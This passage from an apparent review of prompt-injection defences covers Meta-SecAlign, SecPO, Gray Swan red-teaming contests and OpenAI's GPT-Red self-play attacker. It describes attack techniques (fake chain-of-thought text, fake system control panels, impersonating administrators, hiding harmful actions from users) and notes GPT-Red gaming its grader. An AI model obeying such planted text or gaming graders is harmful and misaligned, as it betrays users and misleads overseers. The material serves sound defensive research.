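Beam search's 0% success rate against Gemini 2.5 may also reflect the search's weakness more than the model's robustness. When Shi's team tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, they compared attacks optimised against the defended model with attacks optimised against the undefended one. The attacks built for the defended model did worse in 8 of 24 comparisons. The team suspects that some defences give the search poor feedback while leaving the model vulnerable, and something similar may have happened to beam search on Gemini 2.5.

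In the calendar scenario, a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information worked better than adversarial training. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. However, the warning can also stop users from deliberately sharing their own information, and Shi's team thinks it probably overfits to this simple type of attack.

All these figures are for the model without the other safeguards in Google's products. The training did not noticeably reduce Gemini's general abilities, and the team recommends it as one layer of defence among several.

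### Later tests of Meta-SecAlign

Other researchers have since attacked Meta-SecAlign repeatedly, and their results depend heavily on the attacker. *SecOPD* (2026), which introduces another training defence, compared three kinds of attack on the SEP benchmark. Meta-SecAlign lowered the success rate of fixed attacks from 99% to 29% and of basic adaptive attacks from 99% to 5.5%. Against a PISmith attacker, it lowered the rate only from 98% to 94%. A PISmith attacker trained separately against the new defence succeeded 9% of the time.

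*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a contrary result. Six adaptive attacks on AgentDojo succeeded on average only 12.5% of the time against a 4B Meta-SecAlign model and 5% against an 8B one. But the reported improvements imply that the same attacks succeeded only about 32% and 14% of the time against the undefended models, whereas Nasr's search broke undefended Llama 70B in every scenario. Small models may fail at some attackers' tasks because they are bad at using tools, but the attacks were probably also weak. Readers can therefore infer little from the word "adaptive" until they know how often the attack succeeds against an undefended model.

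New kinds of attack can also succeed without much optimisation. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tests injections that lie dormant until a later, harmless message from the user triggers them. Meta-SecAlign-70B blocked every ordinary injection in about 2,000 AgentDojo episodes. None of the dormant injections took effect immediately, but 11.8% did on the next turn. Meta-SecAlign's training hadn't covered this situation, in which the planted instruction was already in the conversation history and the new message came from the trusted user.

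### A reply from the developers

Meta-SecAlign's developers had called it an initial step, and *SecAlign* (2024) had already suggested optimising injections against the model at every step of fine-tuning. In October 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues tried a version of this in *SecPO*. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner had worked on Meta-SecAlign, and their co-author Chawin Sitawarin had built the search attack for Nasr's study. The team accepts that recent attacks succeed against Meta-SecAlign more than 95% of the time, and blames both the weak attacks it was trained on and its training objective.

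The objective keeps the new model close to a reference model, which here is the undefended one. This normally protects the model's other abilities. But when the input contains an injection, the undefended model tends to obey it, so the objective pulls the new model towards the wrong behaviour. Let $\pi_\theta$ be the model in training and $\pi_0$ the undefended model. Let $y_w$ be the answer to the user's instruction and $y_l$ the answer to the planted one. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and

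$$m=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x')}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x_{\text{inj}})}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x')}\right]$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the reference matters. In Meta-SecAlign, $x'$ is the input with the injection, $x_{\text{inj}}$. In SecPO, $x'$ is the same input without the injection, so the reference behaves like an ideal defender that is as useful as the original model and is unaffected by injections.

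Since $\pi_0$ is fixed, this change affects only the size of each example's update to the model, not its direction. Injections that most influenced the undefended model now get more weight.

For the question of training attackers, the team's larger change was to attack the model with PAIR during training. PAIR tries up to 240 injections for each example, and the model trains on the strong ones. The team then ran Nasr's search on AgentDojo with 800 attempts per task. The search succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against this model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. Across three adaptive attacks, including one that trains its attacker with reinforcement learning, the highest success rate was 13.3%, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The model did about as well as the undefended one on nine benchmarks of ordinary tasks.

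This supports optimising attacks during training much more strongly than anything in the 2025 studies does. Both PAIR and Nasr's search have a language model rewrite attacks in plain language, so the search is partly a stronger version of the training attacker. But the result against the reinforcement-learning attacker suggests the robustness extends beyond attackers of that kind. The defenders ran these tests themselves, and outsiders have had little time to attack the released model. The main tests also exclude attackers who can read the weights, though the team reports some improvement against GCG.

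PAIR doesn't learn from one training step to the next, so this still isn't self-play. The team also released the optimised attacks as a fixed dataset, and training on it without generating new attacks cut the success rate of later attacks by a factor of at least 2.5. That suggests much of the benefit came from using strong attacks, whether or not the attacker kept changing.

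## Public red-teaming competitions against production models

Researchers ran most of the attacks described so far, often against other researchers' published defences. Public competitions let hundreds of outsiders attack commercial models that their developers had already tried to harden. Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company, hosts the largest ones on its Arena, a website where people win prizes for getting AI models to break their rules. These competitions test the models themselves, whereas the contest in Nasr's study mostly tested defences added to a model.

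### The contest of spring 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long contest with \$171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. In each of the 44 scenarios, entrants tried to make an agent break one of its rules, for example by getting an agent acting as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and entrants succeeded against every model in every scenario. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%.

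The team then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including two from outside the contest. A single attack broke between 20% and 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten were enough to break nearly all scenarios for most models. Most models of early 2025 therefore failed one of the weaker tests of robustness, since nobody had adapted the attacks to the new targets.

### The injection contest of late 2025

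The later contest was limited to indirect injection and made it harder to succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts on 13 models by 464 people competing for \$40,000 in prizes. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 used agents that call tools, 15 used coding agents, and 8 used agents that operate a computer through screenshots. Four of these scenarios belonged to a pilot round, which the main results exclude.

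In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The entrant writes part of a marketing email in the user's inbox, and this text has to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. A program checked the action in most scenarios, and a language model graded the answer.

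Entrants had more information than most real attackers. They saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew which action they had to make the agent take. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off separate filters and ran most of the models without extended reasoning.

Attackers succeeded against every model. They succeeded in 8.5% of attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4.8% against Kimi K2, 1.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were also among the more robust models. Capability didn't explain much of the difference, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score about the same on a difficult science test.

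The concealment rule makes these rates understate how often attackers hijacked the agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Opus 4.5 hid the harmful action 24% of the time when it took it, which implies it took the action in about 2% of attempts. A company worried about unauthorized transfers would care about how often an agent takes the harmful action, whether or not it hides it.

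Models probably improved within the year, but comparing these rates with the 27.1% for indirect injections in spring doesn't show by how much, because the later contest used different scenarios and counted only concealed attacks.

### Which models had trained against an attacker

The contest is relevant to self-play only if the models in it had been trained against an attacker. Gemini 2.5 had been, since Shi's team at Google DeepMind described training it on attacks from several automated methods. Even so, attacks succeeded against it at a higher rate than against any of the other 12 models.

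Gemini 2.5 Pro's last-place ranking doesn't show that the training failed, because the contest didn't include a version of the model without it. The training Shi and colleagues describe also concerned agents that call tools and leak private information, while the contest covered many other harmful actions. Gemini did worst with screenshots, where attacks succeeded 16.2% of the time, compared with 8.9% for tool calling. But it would have ranked last even without the screenshot scenarios.

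Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained on fixed attacks, was also in the contest. The organisers kept 217 successful attacks on it for a later benchmark, with at most nine per scenario, so entrants must have broken it in at least 25 of the 33 scenarios without screenshots. This agrees with the results of Nasr's automated search, and the attackers here were people who didn't know which model they were attacking.

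GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 can't be used to test OpenAI's self-play training because they came too early. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), OpenAI has used GPT-Red's attacks in training its production models since GPT-5.3. The two earlier models may have had some similar training, since OpenAI had trained models on an automated red-teamer's attacks as early as 2024.

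The contest results don't show whether the other models, from Anthropic, xAI, Amazon, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, were trained against an automated attacker. Dziemian's team thinks robustness depends more on a developer's training methods than on capability, but the results can't show which methods helped. Opus 4.5's low rate is therefore evidence that hardening can work, but not evidence for or against self-play.

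### Twelve thousand attempts on one model

Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), the organiser's summary, says that more effort always produced more successful attacks. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so an entrant could score again by changing a few words in a working attack. The steady rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that entrants kept finding new weaknesses.

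The number of scenarios broken is a better measure of how widely a model is vulnerable than the share of attempts that succeed. Entrants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of 324 for each of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 80% of the scenarios, but they broke only 13 (35%). Uneven effort probably explains some of this gap, but some scenarios must also have been much harder than others. Entrants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios.

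When the organisers reran successful attacks against the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally broken, they worked at least half the time, but not always. That success rate is enough for an attacker who can send the same email to thousands of people.

### Attacks reused on other models

To test whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% on the other models. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5, and those that had broken GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on it only 1% to 5% of the time.

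The mix of attacks in the collection affects the result. Across the whole collection, 2.5% of attacks worked on Opus 4.5. But at least half of the 44 attacks that had already broken it worked again, so they account for about a third of all the successes against it.

Of the replayed attacks, 16% succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The difference is partly due to 344 attacks that entrants had developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But even if all 344 worked again, that model's rate on the remaining attacks would be about 37%. Gemini 3 Pro therefore resists old attacks better, but it was not in the contest, so no entrant tried to write new ones for it.

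### What human attackers contribute

One entrant devised the most widely effective attack in the contest. It presents everything around the model as a simulation and includes a fake control panel, so that the planted instructions look like system commands. That entrant submitted 63 successful, nearly identical versions, which between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the four other reusable templates also came from one person each. A contest therefore needs many entrants partly to find the few who can devise such attacks.

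Automated attackers can find some of the same tricks as contestants. The most successful of the 27 strategies in the organisers' analysis, with a 4.3% success rate, was to plant text that imitates the model's own reasoning, as if it had already decided to act. Zou and colleagues had already described this trick in the spring contest. A year later, according to MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's researchers said that GPT-Red had found a similar attack that they had never seen before. The scenarios in which GPT-Red outdid human red-teamers came from a replica of the late-2025 contest.

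People also use their knowledge of particular products. Some entrants knew that a coding tool had an option for skipping permission checks, and one told the agent that the option made the checks stricter. Redefining words like this worked only 1.9% of the time across the contest, although Nasr's trained attacker used something similar to beat DataSentinel. The success rate for each strategy is only a rough guide, because a typical attempt combined about four.

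The organisers of these contests chose every goal in advance and specified the exact action, so the contests don't test whether people would think of new goals for an attack. That ability may be one of people's main advantages over an automated attacker. For example, a criminal who knows how a company pays its suppliers might look for a harmful action that the organisers hadn't listed.

### Outside tests of models released in 2026

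Gray Swan also turns its contests into benchmarks, which developers use when they release new models. Schneier on Security quotes results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the document published with the model. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts on a benchmark of indirect injections.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
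| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

The gap between Anthropic's models and the others is large and in the same direction as in the 2025 contest. However, Anthropic published the comparison, and developers can train on some of the attacks Gray Swan collects. Dziemian says developers receive attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, while Gray Swan holds back others for testing. The held-back attacks still come from the same platform and often from the same people. A model could therefore resist them better by learning how Arena entrants tend to attack, much as a co-trained defender learns the patterns of its training attacker.

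The attack success rate for a single model can also vary with the test. For Opus 4.5, the single-attempt rate was 0.5% in the contest, 2.5% when the organisers replayed successful attacks from all models, and 4.7% on the Gray Swan benchmark that The Decoder reported. The contest figure includes all of the entrants' failed attempts, while a benchmark usually includes only attacks that have already worked against at least one model. On the Gray Swan benchmark, other models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%.

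Safeguards outside the model matter too. VentureBeat's headline figure is a 31% success rate for attacks on Anthropic's browser agent, running on Opus 4.8, before the safeguards engaged. The model's rate on the indirect-injection benchmark was far lower, at 0.5% for one attempt. The two tests differ in more than safeguards, so comparing them doesn't show how much the safeguards add.

Comparisons between developers are harder still because their tests differ. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 uses an outside benchmark, an automated attacker called Shade, and an internal test with 129 browser environments. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 uses an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services. Even if each developer's numbers are accurate, a buyer can't use them to rank the models against each other.

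Independent testing on common benchmarks would help. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026) announced a public tracker that includes a benchmark of indirect injections. The company says it pays for these tests itself and controls what it publishes, but it isn't entirely independent of the developers. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its clients and notes that co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Gray Swan also trains Shade on data from the Arena, so testing a model with Shade isn't fully separate from testing it with Arena attacks.

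### One round or fifteen

In the late-2025 contest, entrants could study a response and try again, but the published data don't separate the value of learning from the value of extra attempts. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) separate the two in *Adaptive Adversaries*, using language models as the attackers. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked itself and the other two in 21 scenarios. The attacker remembered earlier rounds, while the defender started each round without that memory, as an agent does when it opens a new email.

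In the first round, attackers succeeded in none of the 315 contests against Opus, none against GPT-5.4, and 1.0% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4, and 16.8% against Gemini. (An earlier abstract of the study by Jain and colleagues, for the machine-learning conference ICML, gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0%.) Success rates were still rising when the attacks reached the 15-round limit.

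In three of the scenarios, the team also gave attackers 15 attempts but hid their earlier attempts and the responses from them. These attackers succeeded in none of 36 contests, while attackers with access to that history succeeded in 13 of 36. In these scenarios, nearly all the benefit of repeated attempts came from learning from earlier ones.

The benchmark's design partly explains the contrast between one round and fifteen, because the team revised the scenarios so that successful attacks could emerge over several rounds. We therefore can't infer from the 0–1% rate on the first round how often a single injection would work elsewhere. The experiment with memory is better evidence, though it is small.

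The models also had opposite weaknesses that average rates did not show. In a larger follow-up, Opus revealed a secret password in 30 of 60 contests and GPT-5.4 in 6. Gemini accepted a forged change to a paper's review scores in 26 of 60, while Opus never did. Training against only one of these attacks would do little to protect the model that is weak to the other.

Replayed attacks again did much worse than attacks aimed at the target. Attack sequences that had worked once succeeded 67% of the time when reused against the same model and 12% against a different one. As in the human contest, attacks transferred more easily in one direction than the other. Sequences that had broken GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those that had broken Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

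Tests by the security vendor Cisco suggest that additional turns don't always help attackers. Using conversations instead of single messages raised the attack success rate from 2.2% to 11.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 2.7% to 24.7% for GPT-5.4, but lowered it for three of Amazon's Nova models. A tester who tries only one of the two approaches could easily rank models wrongly.

### Who enters, what wins and who judges

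Contest entrants choose to take part, so they represent neither ordinary criminals nor the best possible attackers. In the late-2025 contest, the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of attempts and successes. Most of the models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, and success rates were not clearly related to the number of attackers. That makes the ranking of models more credible than the exact rates.

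Prize rules affect what people look for. Gray Swan's rules for the spring contest rewarded the total number of successes, speed and being first, and set aside \$5,000 for people who had never broken a model before. Paying by the number of successes encourages entrants to reuse one good template against easy targets, though they might learn more by working for days on the hardest one. The rules also offered \$10,000 for finding harmless requests that the agents refused, which is a useful check on models that refuse a lot.

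Gray Swan's general rules for the Arena, published in mid-2025, banned automated tools and forbade entrants from sharing attacks before the prizes were awarded. Real attackers can use automated search and trade what they find. A skilled person with a good search program might well achieve higher rates than Dziemian and colleagues report, though ordinary attackers would probably achieve lower ones. Dziemian and colleagues therefore go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single injection, a claim they base on how much entrants knew about each scenario.

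Judging errors can raise or lower the measured success rate. In the spring contest, one entrant had to make an agent write French, and got it to repeat "week-end" a hundred times. Another had to make an agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, and instead convinced it that the insulin was ten times as concentrated, so the price seemed fair. The automated judges accepted both. Entrants could appeal rejected attacks but had no reason to appeal wrongly accepted ones, so appeals would tend to raise the success rate. In the later contest, entrants decided which attempts to submit for judging, and any success they didn't submit counted as a failure.

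Contests may also be finding it harder to recruit capable attackers. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched the Arena with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that it offers \$300,000 in prizes, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, with new scenarios each week until 2 November. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes more technical skill, and that fewer people are both able and willing to do it. In 2024, the Arena's best performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. If models become harder to break while fewer capable people try, success rates will fall for both reasons, and contest results alone can't show how much each contributed.

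Fredrikson also said that the public Arena offers only versions of models that have guardrails. If those guardrails include the separate filters that the organisers had asked vendors to switch off in 2025, a lower success rate in the new contest could come from better filters rather than better-trained models. To test self-play, the same people would have to attack two versions of one model, one co-trained and one not, under the same safeguards.

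## GPT-Red and GPT-5.6: self-play at the scale of a production model

In July 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a family of production models, and described GPT-Red, the automated attacker it had used to harden them. GPT-Red learned by self-play on a much larger scale than any attacker described so far. GPT-5.6 resisted nearly all of GPT-Red's attacks in some tests, and every attack that OpenAI replayed from the late-2025 human contest. But on an outside benchmark of injections, the flagship GPT-5.6 model did barely better than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

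### How GPT-Red develops an attack

Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red by training GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, to attack other models. In a typical injection task, a defender is working for a user, and GPT-Red may change one part of what the defender will read, such as a search result, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. Its goal might be to make the defender send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text before changing it.

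GPT-Red has two tools. One is a terminal, where it writes drafts and runs programs. The other inserts a draft, runs the defender on it and reports what happened. The report can include the defender's whole run, comments from judge models, and the probabilities the defender gave to the tokens it produced. GPT-Red then edits the draft and tries again, within a limited number of queries.

GPT-Red can also automate the search. In one published example, it wrote a program that tested five versions of an attack five times each. In another, it worked out a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing the range of possible numbers. Few real attackers would see this much of a commercial model's behaviour, but the extra information helps an attacker used for training because it can make up for a limited number of queries.

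### The loop and its rewards

Each iteration of training has seven steps.

1. The system samples a task, consisting of a conversation and some files, and picks a defender.
2. It chooses where the attacker may insert text and what the attack should achieve, such as deleting every file or posting a secret key to a website.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version. The system discards the test runs.
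4. Automated checks decide whether the attack is legitimate. An invalid attack earns no reward.
5. The system inserts the attack, and the defender resumes its work from that point.
6. The system scores whether the attacker reached its goal and whether the defender finished the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Step 6 scores the attacker and defender separately, so the attacker's loss is not automatically the defender's gain. In direct injection, the contest is often symmetric because a program can check whether the defender kept a rule, such as never revealing a PIN. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful one possible.

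The checks in step 4 are needed because an attacker optimized this heavily will cheat if it can, for instance by editing parts of the defender's run that no outsider could reach. Programs and language models check that the attack has the right format and stays within its limits. In jailbreak tasks, they also reject attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask the defender to translate it. Wallace and colleagues judged these checks highly effective after a qualitative review.

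Attackers in OpenAI's experiments still found loopholes in the scoring. In one task, the system message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grader counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues call such tricks common. These tricks earn the attacker reward without exposing a real security problem, and a defender that learns to avoid them has learned something about the grader. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, reports that later tests used improved grading to remove this kind of ambiguity.

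The whole run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models. The team says no published safety training run has been larger.

### Many defenders instead of one

Early versions of GPT-Red trained against a single defender and suffered mode collapse, which makes sense given the rewards. If one style of attack works best against the only target, the attacker gains little by trying others.

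The team's remedy was to train the attacker against many defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, so that no single style would work on all of them. They illustrated this with an early attacker trained against nine frozen defenders. When they tried the attacks that had worked on one defender on the other eight, many did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses. This supports the claim that training against several defenders produces more varied attacks, but it doesn't measure how much that variety helps a model trained on the attacks.

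Updating the defenders also seems to matter. When the team trained only the attacker, it learned mainly to break the defender it trained against, did worse against others, and was more likely to collapse. In a self-play run, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. This is encouraging because an attacker that was only cycling through the same strategies would have got somewhat worse against old defenders.

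Another experiment tested more directly whether the defender benefits. The team trained a smaller GPT-5 model against each of three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt, the same kind of model with access to the query tool, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This result was much clearer than those from MAGIC's experiments with a frozen attacker.

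But the test probably favoured self-play. The team measured average resistance to direct injection, apparently over the same six benchmarks they later used for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's own attacker models generated the attacks in five of the six, and most of those attacks came from trained attackers. The self-play defender had therefore practised against opponents more like the ones in the test. Only the sixth benchmark, Tensor Trust, consists of attacks that people wrote, in an online game. A separate comparison on that benchmark would better test transfer to outside attackers.

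### What GPT-5.6 trained on

GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in this loop. OpenAI said in its July announcement that GPT-Red had finished training before the company used it to generate injections for GPT-5.6.

GPT-5.6 therefore belongs with models trained on attacks from an attacker prepared beforehand, although this attacker was much better prepared than most. This arrangement lets OpenAI mix the attacks into the ordinary training of a large model and keep GPT-Red's skills out of the product. However, GPT-Red could not learn new attacks in response to GPT-5.6's improvements.

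A slower loop also runs from one release to the next. OpenAI had been training its production models on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement. Each hardened model could then serve as a target for the next attacker. The defenders GPT-Red trained against included past models up to GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.5 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, but GPT-Red then trained against GPT-5.5 and could reliably break it. The result resembles the nine rounds in Go, where a defender learned to beat its current attacker and then lost to the next one, although GPT-Red is a larger effort than its precursors and not just another round of the same training. This kind of test matters most, but neither the paper nor the announcement reports one for GPT-5.6, which would require an attacker newly trained against it.

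### OpenAI's own tests

The table places OpenAI's main tests of GPT-5.6 on the ladder from the opening section. Where the system card has separate results for the three models in the family, the table shows the figure for Sol, the flagship.

| Test | Origin of the attacks | Place on the ladder | Resisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, new datasets and coding | GPT-Red | Training attacker, new tasks | Just over 50% to 89% |
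| Live attacks in the 2025 contest's scenarios | GPT-Red | Training attacker, new tasks | About 96% of attempts |
| Direct injections | GPT-Red | Training attacker, new tasks | 99.95% |
| Fake reasoning | A specialised run of a trained attacker | Training attacker, new tasks | 95.9% |
| Search and function calling | Known attacks, strengthened | Replayed attacks | 91.0% |
| Attacks from the 2025 contest | People | Replayed attacks | 100% |

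The first row combines several tests. In one, the team measured the success rate of each attack in a set from GPT-Red, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This shows whether training on weaker attacks helps against stronger ones, but GPT-Red wrote both. The team also held back one dataset from each broad domain, such as web search, and kept agentic coding out of this training entirely.

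The resistance rates on these tests are the lowest that Wallace and colleagues report for GPT-5.6. At the lowest rate, close to half of the attacks worked. The team deliberately chose difficult attacks, and errors in the labels and grading can prevent any model from scoring 100%, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. But GPT-5.6 remained vulnerable to a fair number of attacks from its own training attacker in unfamiliar settings.

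The second row covers GPT-Red's live attacks on GPT-5.6 in OpenAI's replica of the late-2025 contest. GPT-Red could test draft attacks on the model and revise them. GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so this was not a test against an outside attacker, even though GPT-Red adapted its attacks and the scenarios were new. An outside attacker with different methods could do better even with less skill.

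The success rate in this test fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The system card defines this rate as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the defender, so GPT-Red's early drafts count as attempts. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at a rate of about 3.8%, many attacks get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts.

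This average doesn't show how many scenarios GPT-Red broke. With a hundred attempts per scenario, GPT-Red could get the same average by breaking about 4% of the scenarios or nearly all of them.

OpenAI also tested for excessive refusals and loss of ability, and reports in the announcement that the model's normal capabilities were unaffected.

### Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning

GPT-5.6 improved most against planted text that imitates the model's own reasoning, which OpenAI calls a fake chain-of-thought attack. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-Red altered a search result so that it seemed to contain the defender's own reasoning about a made-up company policy. The defender acted as if it had already thought the matter through and ran a command that sent out simulated private data.

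The attack appeared only late in self-play, after simpler ones such as telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. The defender had presumably learned to resist those by then, so the attack illustrates the pressure that co-training is meant to create.

On a collection of direct injections of this type, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.1 had learned which instructions take priority but had not trained on attacks from a strong automated red-teamer. That training was introduced between the two models, but other things changed too, so the gain may not come from it alone. GPT-5.1's low score is also partly a selection effect, because the attacks came from a trained attacker that had specialised in this type of injection. The result shows that a developer can largely fix a known weakness, but not whether the model would resist a new kind of attack.

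Wallace and colleagues state in a footnote that GPT-Red discovered the attack independently, and they credit concurrent work by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, whose 2026 paper *Prompt injection as role confusion* describes the same attack. Contestants in Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition had already used a version of it. This overlap is good news for defence, because if a training attacker independently finds the tricks that outsiders use, a model trained on its attacks will be better prepared for those outsiders.

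### GPT-Red against people

In the most widely reported result about GPT-Red, it succeeded in 84% of the contest's scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Both attacked GPT-5.1, so the figures measure how good GPT-Red is at attacking an older model and don't show how well GPT-5.6 resists human attackers.

They do make it less likely that GPT-5.6 trained against a weak attacker, which was DataSentinel's problem. GPT-Red also did well outside its training environments. In one test, it was given a description of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, and a simulation to practise on. It then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut a price to \$0.50, order an expensive item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order. In another test, against a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, it had to find attacks for ten data-theft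 tasks. It kept finding them on the harder tasks after GPT-5.5, which had the same tools but no training as an attacker, had stalled.

The human figure is a less impressive benchmark than it sounds. GPT-5.5, with no special training and no chance to test its attacks, did about as well as the people. Contestants in the original competition, which Dziemian and colleagues organised, spread their efforts over 13 models without knowing which one they were attacking. In Nasr's study, however, people as a group did better than the automated search. Whether people or automated attackers do better seems to depend a good deal on how much effort each puts into a particular target.

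The team cautions that people may find attacks GPT-Red would miss. This is reasonable, because GPT-Red works on goals and insertion points that the system gives it. For example, a person can notice that an assistant trusts calendar invitations from a colleague's hacked account and build an attack around that.

The last row of the table of OpenAI's tests covers old attacks written by humans. OpenAI reran the contest's dataset of injections on GPT-5.6, and none worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. Nobody had written these attacks for GPT-5.6, so the model could have many undiscovered weaknesses despite the perfect score. The result still matters because the people who wrote the attacks had no part in GPT-Red's training.

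### The outside benchmark

Figures published by others are less favourable to GPT-5.6. In the Gray Swan results that Schneier on Security quotes from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, almost the same as the 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI has since published results from a Gray Swan test of its own models in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra, the successor released in September, continued the GPT-Red approach. On a benchmark of 1,810 attacks selected from the Arena's contests in early 2026, Sol's rate was 27.0% and Astra's was 8.5%.

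The next table compares these outside results with the success rates of GPT-Red's own indirect injections. Terra and Luna are the cheaper versions of GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rates against them come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | GPT-Red, per attempt | Gray Swan, 15 attempts (Anthropic's card) | Gray Swan, 15 attempts (OpenAI's card) |
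|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | – | 8.5% |

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Sol is the strongest evidence against the claim that training on GPT-Red's attacks gives general robustness. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 improved on earlier models in all of the company's own evaluations, but on the outside benchmark Sol improved on GPT-5.5 by less than one percentage point. GPT-5.5 had already been trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors, so the comparison suggests only that the latest round of training added little protection against the benchmark's attacks. It can't show how much the earlier rounds contributed.

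The earlier rounds may well have helped. On OpenAI's tests with known attacks, GPT-5.1 resisted 64.9% of injections through connectors and 42.3% of the stronger ones through search and function calling. GPT-5.2 resisted 97.1% and 56.8%, and Sol resisted 100% and 91.0%. OpenAI has since retired both tests because recent models do too well on them.

The three GPT-5.6 models also rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of test. Against GPT-Red, Luna was slightly more robust than Sol, but the three models differed by less than one percentage point. That may be noise, so it is safer to treat them as about equally robust to GPT-Red. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol. A customer who had seen only the GPT-Red results would not have known that Luna was much weaker against other attacks. Perhaps a small model can learn to recognise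 patterns in the training attacker's attacks as well as a large one can, but is worse at applying the underlying rule to other attacks.

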